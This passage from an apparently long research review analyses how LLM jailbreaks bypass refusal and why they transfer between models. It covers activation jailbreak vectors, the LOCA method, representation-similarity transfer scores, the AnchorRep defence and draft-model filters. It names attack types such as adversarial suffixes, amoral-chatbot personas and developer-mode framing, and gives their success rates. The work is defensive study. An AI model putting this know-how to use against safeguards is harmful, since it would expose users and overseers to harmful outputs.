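Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They subtracted the average activation for plain harmful requests from the average for the same requests with a given type of jailbreak. The resulting jailbreak vector describes how that type of jailbreak typically moves the activations.

Vectors from different jailbreak types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. A vector for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, was much less similar to the others.

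The main test was whether subtracting one jailbreak type's vector would stop other types from working. The researchers chose jailbroken requests that a model had answered, ran them again while subtracting a vector at every token, and counted how many still worked. They also tried each vector after removing its component along a harmfulness direction, which they computed from harmful and harmless questions. As a further comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The table gives averages over all the types for the four models that were easiest to jailbreak.

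| Model | Jailbreak vector | Without the harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

Subtracting a jailbreak vector stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, including types that look nothing like the one the vector came from. For example, a vector computed from meaningless suffixes also worked against jailbreaks that use personas and stories. Three Llama models showed the same pattern, although the researchers had only two or three effective jailbreaks to test on each.

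The middle column suggests that much of what the vectors share is a weaker harmfulness signal. Without that part, the vectors still worked better than random ones, and in MPT they worked almost as well as before, so it can't be all they share. How much a jailbreak weakened the signal also didn't predict how often it succeeded. For example, asking for the answer as a poem weakened the signal more than most jailbreaks did but was among the less successful types, with a success rate of 30 to 63%.

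Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery take the results as a sign that different jailbreaks share an internal mechanism. A simpler possibility is that subtracting any of the vectors stops jailbreaks by pushing the model towards refusing in general. All the vectors come from jailbreaks that work, so each partly describes the difference between a model that is about to refuse and one that is about to answer. Arditi and colleagues showed that a strong enough push towards refusal makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it would presumably also stop a jailbreak that had worked in an entirely different way. In Qwen, the model in which the intervention stopped the most jailbreaks, it also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 16 percentage points, so its effect was not limited to jailbreaks.

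### How both results can be right

One study tested whether the same change to the activations can undo different jailbreaks, and the other tested whether different jailbreaks leave the same traces in the activations. If a single mechanism controls refusal in a model, the same change could undo different jailbreaks even though they leave different traces.

Suppose the projection is the sum of two signals, one for harmful content and one for whether a refusal would fit the instructions, and the model refuses when the sum is 2 or more. A plain harmful request gives 4 + 1 = 5, so the model refuses. Telling the request as a story hides the harm, which lowers the first signal and gives 0 + 1 = 1. Adding rules that forbid the usual language of refusal leaves the harm obvious but lowers the second signal, giving 4 − 3 = 1. The model answers in both of these cases.

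Adding 3 to the projection brings both to 4 and restores refusal, whichever signal the jailbreak had changed. But a probe trained only on stories could learn that a weak harmfulness signal means the jailbreak will succeed. It would then wrongly predict that the model will refuse the request with the list of rules, because the harmfulness signal there is still 4.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong, which is direct evidence for something like this. Kirch and colleagues' main probes also averaged activations over all layers, so they could pick up differences between jailbreaks in the early layers, even when those differences have little influence by the time the model decides.

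### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

A jailbreak vector averaged over many prompts can hide differences in how the individual prompts work. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) therefore try to explain why a particular jailbreak worked. Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that a model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It then searches for a small number of changes to the model's activations on the jailbroken version that make the model refuse again.

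Each change affects one feature at one token. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, so a person can often tell what they represent from the texts that activate them. A change sets the feature to the value it has at a matching token of the plain request. Testing every possible change would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each one:

estimated effect = slope × (value in plain request − value in jailbroken request)

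The slope is how fast the gap between the model's predictions for the two prompts changes as the feature grows stronger. If the gap falls by 0.5 per unit and the feature is 3 units stronger in the plain request, the estimated effect is −1.5. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates all the slopes, and repeats.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. On average, it restored refusal with about six changes in Llama 3.1 8B, nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen3 8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods, adapted for the same task, usually failed even with 20 changes. Both methods chose all their changes at once and averaged over tokens, and LOCA did worse when the researchers made it do the same.

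In one of their cases, Llama 3.1 answered a request for help with acquiring firearms illegally when told that it was in developer mode. Strengthening a middle-layer feature that responds to harmful requests, and weakening another that responds to requests for computer code, was enough to make the model refuse. The jailbreak seems to have hidden the harm and made the request resemble an ordinary programming task.

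At an early layer, producing a refusal in the same case took five changes, and the result was much harder to interpret. The last change strengthened a feature that usually responds to harmless questions. It is odd that this would lead to a refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature.

The locations of LOCA's changes fit the idea that separate early steps lead to a common gate. In the early layers of Llama 3.1, most changes were at tokens in the user's request. By the middle layers, most were at punctuation and the tokens that the chat format adds after the request, where other researchers have found the refusal signal.

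One reason to be careful with these explanations is that LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matches the first token of the original refusal. In about 10% of the successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1, the harmful reply began with the same token as the refusal, for example because the model declined first and then answered in its developer mode. LOCA can't explain these cases. It still did better than the earlier methods when the researchers judged full replies to 50 of the jailbreaks.

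Second, as with the jailbreak vectors, a change that restores refusal need not reverse what the jailbreak did. LOCA worked about as well when the researchers matched the tokens of the two prompts at random. If it makes little difference which token of the plain request a value comes from, some of the changes may just add a general signal that the request is harmful.

### Several routes to the same outcome

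The evidence favours several routes past refusal, most of which end with a weak signal at the same late stage. The evidence for this shared ending is stronger than the evidence for separate routes. Successful suffixes lower the projection in all four of Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' models, and a vector from one type of jailbreak stops most other types. The best evidence for separate routes is that jailbreaks can succeed with or without hiding the harm. The probes' failures on unfamiliar methods also suggest separate routes but could have a more mundane explanation, and LOCA's most readable example is only one case.

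The best attack method differs from model to model, which would also be hard to explain if there were only one route past refusal. If every jailbreak worked by hiding harm, for instance, the method that hides it best should usually work best on any model. If there are several routes, safety training can close one in one model and a different one in another, and the most successful method is the one that uses a route still open. Two models can also share a route but differ in how far a given text moves them along it, as models A and B do.

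Nobody has yet traced how the same jailbreak works in two models to see which of these happens. LOCA could be used for this, since it explains one case in one model at a time, but Kumar and Ahuja did not compare explanations of the same jailbreak across models. That comparison would first require matching the two models' features, because each autoencoder has its own dictionary.

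## Do models that represent text alike share more failures?

Researchers can measure how similarly two models represent the same texts, without matching individual features, and then check whether more similar models comply with more of the same jailbreaks. If they do, many failures probably come from what the models have in common rather than from accidents in one model's training. The idea goes back to research on image classifiers.

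### Fragile patterns and converging models

An image classifier that labels a photo correctly can get it wrong after a program changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that such changes exploit real patterns in the data rather than a quirk of one network.

Suppose a classifier tells cats (*y* = 1) from dogs (*y* = −1), and *f*(*x*) measures some pattern in picture *x*. The pattern is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. A useful pattern is fragile if an attacker can bring that average down to zero or below by making a small change to each picture. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't penalize a network for using fragile patterns.

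To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a classifier mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then labelled the picture as that class. To a person, most of the labels looked wrong. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still labelled about 63% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The altered pixels must have carried patterns that help identify each class in ordinary pictures. Attacks made on the original network most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the altered pictures.

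If jailbreaks work in the same way, models trained on similar text should learn the same fragile patterns and fail on the same inputs.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that more capable models represent inputs in increasingly similar ways, even if their architectures and training data differ, because they all model the same world. If so, capable models should share more failures with one another than weak models do, even when they come from different developers. It is unclear how far this convergence has gone. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models, similarity rose with the language models' ability but reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

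### Comparing neighbours

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) ran the largest test of these ideas on jailbreaks in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of their work on jailbreak strength. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. This gave 380 source-target pairs, counting each direction separately.

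They measured similarity by checking which prompts each model places close together. The next table shows this for four prompts, listing only the nearest neighbour of each.

| Prompt | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | Recipe for cake | Recipe for cake |
| Recipe for cake | Recipe for bread | Recipe for bread |
| Poem about bread | Poem about cake | Recipe for bread |
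| Poem about cake | Poem about bread | Recipe for cake |

Each model has four links from a prompt to its neighbour. Two are the same in both models, so there are six different links in total, and the similarity is 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33. The real comparison used the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless instructions. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred by chance.

Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so this measure avoids the problem that makes raw refusal directions impossible to compare. It also works for models whose activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

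### Allowing for strong and weak attacks

We can learn little about transfer from the failures of weak jailbreaks, and unreliable jailbreaks are common. Angell and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, at least one response got the lowest possible harmfulness score and at least one got the highest.

Their transfer score therefore compares jailbreaks by their strength on the source, which is the average score over the ten responses. The transfer score is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. Suppose two jailbreaks worked on the target, with source strengths of 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed, with source strengths of 0.6 and 0.1. The jailbreak that worked was stronger in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.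 The researchers averaged the scores for the two directions.

This score has the advantage that a robust target doesn't automatically lower it. If only a few jailbreaks work on the target, the score is still high if those few were among the strongest on the source.

No highly similar pair of models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity is not the only reason models share failures. In a talk on the paper, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose, but said it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The tighter correlation fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, although only a few of the 20 models are that large.

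The correlation could also have a simpler cause, such as shared training data or safety methods. Models from the same family often have these in common, and they also represented text more similarly than models from different families did.

An audience member at the talk raised a related objection. A Llama model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, but it would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection. Chang and colleagues' results suggest the problem is real, since two models built on the same pretraining run often failed on different prompts after training on different safety examples.

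### Making one model more like another

A correlation can't show whether similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity deliberately. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to harmless instructions. Fine-tuning tends to weaken refusal, so they added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data. They never sent the teacher a harmful request during this training.

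They did this with three pairs of models, pairing a teacher from one family with a student from another. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, because similarity between any two of the 20 models rarely exceeded 0.5. Most of the rise came early in training.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose after the training, both for jailbreaks that were strong on the student and for adversarial suffixes made for it. According to Angell, the transfer rate for suffixes rose only marginally in the smallest pair, but by around half or more in the larger ones.

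This is better evidence than the correlation. The teacher stayed the same throughout, so a change in its robustness can't explain the result. But the student may have become more robust, which would also raise transfer. A jailbreak that still works on a more robust student is probably stronger in general, and so more likely to work on the teacher or any other model. Testing the same jailbreaks on a third, unrelated model would help separate this explanation from similar representations, because only general strength should raise transfer to that model.

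At least one student became more robust to one jailbreak. Angell described a persona in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. It worked on Qwen 2.5 7B almost every time but seldom on Llama 3.1 8B. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, Qwen mostly refused it too. Making models more alike may spread resistance as well as weakness, although refusals in the training data may also have helped. When the data contained no refusals, the student lost its ability to refuse.

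The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study used only three pairs of models, each trained once. Transfer didn't rise consistently with similarity, which the researchers attributed to measuring similarity at a single layer. They wrote in an earlier abstract that the training "causally" increases transfer, but changed the word to "systematically" in the final one, which is a weaker claim and fits the evidence better.

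### Personas and ciphers

Angell and colleagues also found that personas transferred far more often than ciphers, which scramble the letters of a request by a fixed rule. They think this is because personas are ordinary language, which models represent in similar ways, while a cipher relies on the quirks of one model.

Part of the difference is probably in how well models can read altered text. In the talk, Angell pointed out that a model may misread a request with its vowels removed and give a harmless answer to a different question. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted encoded requests because it couldn't decode them. A cipher can therefore fail on a new model because the model doesn't understand the request, even if it would have answered had it understood. This has little to do with how the model learned to refuse.

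Personas don't transfer to every model either. The amoral chatbot persona is among the most successful jailbreaks in the collection, but it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models, and it failed on most of the models most of the time.

### Similarity within and between families

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested a different measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, on harmful prompts. For each model, they recorded how similar its activations were for every pair of prompts. They then scored how well two models' lists of similarities matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change this score either. They made adversarial suffixes on 20 open models and counted how often each model's suffixes worked on the others.

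Within three model families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.910. Between families it was −0.336, so more similar models tended to share fewer successful suffixes. Three other measures of similarity also gave positive correlations within families and negative ones between them.

The 0.910 correlation excludes one model, Hermes-2, whose suffixes worked well on related models, while theirs seldom worked on it. Including Hermes-2 lowers the correlation to 0.783.

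The correlation also pools all the model families. Fifteen of the 26 pairs come from the Mistral family, whose members are extremely similar and easy to break. Each of these 15 pairs has a higher average published transfer rate than any of the other 11. If the 15 also rank highest on similarity, which seems likely from the published ranges, that alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.73, even if similarity had no effect within any family.

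Looking at one target at a time removes this problem, because the target's robustness is then the same for every source. The table gives the percentage of requests that six Mistral-family models answered, with averages calculated from the published rates.

| Target | Its own suffixes | Suffixes from the rest of its family | Suffixes from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 81 | 73 | 74 |
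| Zephyr | 65 | 57 | 56 |
| Starling | 75 | 54 | 44 |
| OpenChat | 77 | 49 | 42 |
| Mistral | 69 | 32 | 27 |
| Solar | 42 | 21 | 16 |

On four of the six models, suffixes from the same family worked 5 to 10 percentage points more often than suffixes from other families. On the other two, there was almost no difference. The clearest case is Starling and OpenChat, whose representations are nearly identical. Suffixes from either one worked on the other 73 to 78% of the time, at least 16 points more often than suffixes from any other model. So similarity seems to matter, but much less than the target's robustness does.

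Some of the apparent transfer in these figures is probably just weakness in the target model. Suffixes made on Baichuan2 never worked on that model, but NeuralChat answered 73% of requests that carried them. Wertheizer and colleagues counted every suffix, whether or not it had worked on its source model. The transfer score in the other study is designed to avoid counting a target's weakness as transfer.

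Differences in robustness can also explain the negative correlation between families. Qwen and Yi represent harmful prompts much like the Llama models, and most of these models are hard to break. The Mistral models represent the prompts very differently but are easy to break, so suffixes from almost any model work on them. The most similar pairs from different families therefore show the least transfer, mainly because of how robust the models are.

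### Pushing models apart

AnchorRep is also a defence. Wertheizer and colleagues trained a model to make its representations of harmful prompts less similar to those of a second model, the anchor, whose weights they left unchanged. The training used only 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks. They applied the defence to five models and tested each with 2,000 suffixes made on 20 models. Transferred suffixes then worked at most 1.1% of the time, according to the headline figures.

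The largest drop was in Mistral, from 36% to 1.1%. The other four models started at only about 1 to 3%, so their results add little evidence.

The result still supports a causal role for shared representations. The defended model had seen no suffixes during training, so it can't have memorised them. Its representations of harmful prompts moved away from the anchor's, while those of harmless text hardly changed. Transfer fell when the researchers made the models less alike, which fits the distillation experiment, where increasing similarity raised transfer.

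However, besides reducing similarity, the training also moved harmful prompts towards the model's refusal direction, kept harmless activations and answers close to the originals, and for some models included example refusals. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained Mistral with different amounts of repulsion from the anchor to test how much the repulsion contributed.

| Repulsion from the anchor | Similarity on harmful prompts | Transferred suffixes that worked | Extra refusals of borderline harmless requests |
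|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.0% | 32 points |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.0% | 76 points |
| As chosen | 0.28 | 1.1% | 4 points |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.5% | 49 points |

The suffixes stopped working even without repulsion, so the other parts of the training were enough to block them. The chosen amount of repulsion kept the model from refusing too many harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues report that repulsion alone also blocks nearly all attacks, but only at a strength that makes the model answer harmless prompts with gibberish. A model damaged this way may fail to give a harmful answer for reasons unrelated to any shared weakness.

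Two other results suggest that the defence makes models more robust in general. In some tests the anchor was an unaltered copy of the model being defended, and attack success still fell, so the defence can work without moving a model's representations away from those of other models. The defended models also resisted many new attacks made specifically for them. If the training had removed only the weaknesses they shared with other models, new weaknesses should have been about as easy to find as before.

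Some attacks designed for the defended models still worked. Attacks that change the vectors a model receives in place of words succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two largest models. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% before the defence. The researchers suggest that changes in meaning can bypass the part of the representation that their training alters. This fits poorly with the idea that one shared pattern explains most jailbreaks, because readable rewritings are among the attacks most likely to work on several models.

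### Small models as an early warning

If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on small ones, a company could try each prompt on a small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that does this in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. Models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters generate several draft answers. A separate guard model then checks the prompt together with the drafts and either blocks the prompt or passes it to the large model.

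The drafts help because a disguised request can look harmless until a model answers it. A guard that read only the prompts caught 71.6% of one type of jailbreak aimed at a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Waiting for the large model's own answer would give the guard more information, but would take longer and use more computation.

Cai and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones. They made 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large models and collected about 4.2 million responses to them from six small ones. Transfer rates varied, but the small models' rate of unsafe answers differed noticeably between malicious and harmless prompts. The filter relies only on this difference, so no small model's response has to match what the large model would write.

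Across two attack methods, the filter missed an average of 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than the same guard reading only the prompts. The standard deviation was 32.9%, about as large as the average, so the benefit must have been small or absent for some combinations of attack and model. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

The small models only need to fail on the inputs where the large one fails, and they can fail on many others too. That is a realistic hope, because attacks that beat robust models usually beat weaker ones as well. But a small model's answer is useful only if the model understands the prompt. If only the large model can decode a cipher, the small models would probably write harmless drafts. They would probably do the same for any jailbreak that depends on a quirk of the large model, and an attacker who knew about the filter could look for one.

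### Where models share failures and where they don't

These results fit with the evidence of model-specific failures if the extent to which models share failures depends on the kind of input. Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to represent a story or a role in similar ways. Nothing comparable leads two vision-language models to turn an odd pattern of pixels into the same vectors, and image attacks hardly ever transfer between models. Adversarial suffixes fall somewhere in between.

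How often models share failures also depends on how closely related they are. Starling and OpenChat have nearly the same representations and break on each other's suffixes about as often as on their own. Models from different families usually have less similar representations, and they differ enough in robustness to hide the effect of similarity. Even within a family, most models were easier to break with their own suffixes than with their relatives', so models with very similar representations can still have weaknesses of their own.

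The studies also measure agreement at different levels of detail. The transfer score combines 33 methods, so two models could get a high score mainly because both are more vulnerable to personas than to ciphers, even if a given persona unlocks different requests in each. Chang and colleagues found this kind of difference between separate pretraining runs. Nobody has yet tested whether similar representations predict agreement at that finer level. Such a test would require subtracting the average effects of templates and requests for models from different families.
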